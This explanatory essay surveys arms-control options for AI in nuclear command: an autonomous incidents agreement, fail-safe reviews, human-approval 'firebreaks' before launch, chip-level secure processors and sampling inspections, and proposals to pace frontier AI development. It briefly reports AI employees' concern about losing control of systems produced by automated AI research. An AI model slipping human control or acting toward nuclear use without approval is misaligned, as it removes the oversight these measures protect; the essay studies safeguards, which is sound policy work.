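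Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement in 2021. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating close together. It barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, for example, and officers met every year to review complaints. A version for autonomous craft might set minimum distances, require recognisable signals and provide a channel for declaring that a drone had malfunctioned.

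Navies could verify much of this with radar tracks and video, which would show whether a drone had come too close even though nobody could inspect its software. But a government could still blame a deliberate provocation on a fault, because the recordings would not show whether an officer had ordered the approach. The 1972 agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, although an underwater drone following a missile submarine is one of the encounters that matter most for deterrence. China might resist any rule that seemed to accept American patrols near its coast, and the United States might resist one that kept its drones away from that coast.

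India and Pakistan could start more simply, by extending an existing agreement. Since 2005 they have agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Including them could make an accident like the one in 2022 easier to explain, particularly if the two countries also agreed to report malfunctions immediately. It would not have stopped the strike on Nur Khan, which was deliberate. India would probably want any cruise missile rule to take account of China.

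Fail-safe reviews require less cooperation from an adversary, because each state examines its own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick.

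AI makes the reviewers' work harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. A commercial model may change with each update, and few people understand both frontier AI and nuclear operations. Reviewers would therefore need to trace information across organisations, from the intelligence analyst who used a language model to the officer who briefs the president. Shanahan's proposal that officials disclose any use of generative AI would make this easier.

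Foreign governments could verify only that a state had announced a review and perhaps published a summary. That is weak evidence for a rival, but the main benefit of a review is that a government can find and fix dangerous faults, which it can do without telling anyone. Objections would come mostly from within the state, from military commands that dislike outside scrutiny and officials who put speed first. Israel would have to keep any review secret.

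### Limits on launch software and checks on chips

Kimball would go further and keep AI physically disconnected from launch authority. Software could still help officers interpret a warning, but a person would have to pass the result to the launch authority. He would also forbid AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to revise them during a war. He would add "firebreaks", automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. States would report regularly to a standing group of experts. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists made a broader appeal in Rome for governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

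The limits fit the existing pledges well but would be very hard for outsiders to check. Arms control has traditionally relied on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two could look identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, since the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are learning to interpret the inside of a neural network, but they cannot yet produce evidence that every expert would accept.

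An inspector could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Comparing fingerprints from two visits would show whether the program had changed, but not what it does. An inspector could also confirm that no cable joined a warning computer to a launch system, but would have to enter a command post to do so, and could check only the posts the state chose to show. Every nuclear-armed state would have reason to refuse such inspections, because a visitor who can confirm that a system is safe may also learn how to disable it.

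An unverified promise could still be useful because it would give officers and legislators grounds to object to a system that broke it. A confident state would give up little by making one. The ban on AI in targeting would meet more resistance than the gap between warning and launch, particularly from armed forces that already use AI to find targets in conventional war. Russia might object to any gap that prevented its Perimeter system from working after the country's leaders were dead.

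Physical checks are more promising for the chips that train large models. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a secure processor to each chip and suggest how rivals could trust it. Two blocs could each design a processor for the chip, which would stop working if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor without the other noticing. Both would still have to trust the casing that protects the processors, which might mean putting one bloc's casing inside the other's. Inspectors would also need a register of chip factories.

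Their sampling method detects large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating. If inspectors test one chip in every thousand and a state tampers with 3,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that they test at least one of the altered chips (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the state tampers with ten, the chance is about 1 per cent. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so inspectors would probably catch a secret attempt. A program that sorts radar tracks might need only a few. Checks on chips could therefore support an agreement on frontier AI but would reveal almost nothing about a nuclear command system.

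Suspicion of the hardware is already a problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. China is unlikely to accept an American design, and American chipmakers would probably resist showing their own designs to Chinese inspectors.

### Proposals to slow frontier AI

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* quotes their warning that companies "could be close to automating AI research". They were mainly concerned about losing control of the resulting systems, but a slower pace would also give nuclear planners more time to understand a rival's new abilities before reacting.

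Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Evaluators with access to a company's computers could check whether it was waiting, but a foreign government would know much less. It could photograph data centres by satellite and estimate their power use, but the same chips can serve customers one week and run AI research the next. To tell the difference, it would need inspections or secure processors, and neither is ready for use between countries that distrust each other.

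The aim of primacy conflicts directly with such proposals. If the United States were six months ahead and China did not slow down, two waits of 90 days would use up the whole lead. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, who advises Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape rules to suit themselves. Beijing may be no more willing. Qing Yuan's November essays in *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion but did not propose slowing down, and a state in second place might fear that an agreement would keep it there. If both countries waited at the same points in development, neither would lose ground, but each government would have to know when the other's companies had reached those points.
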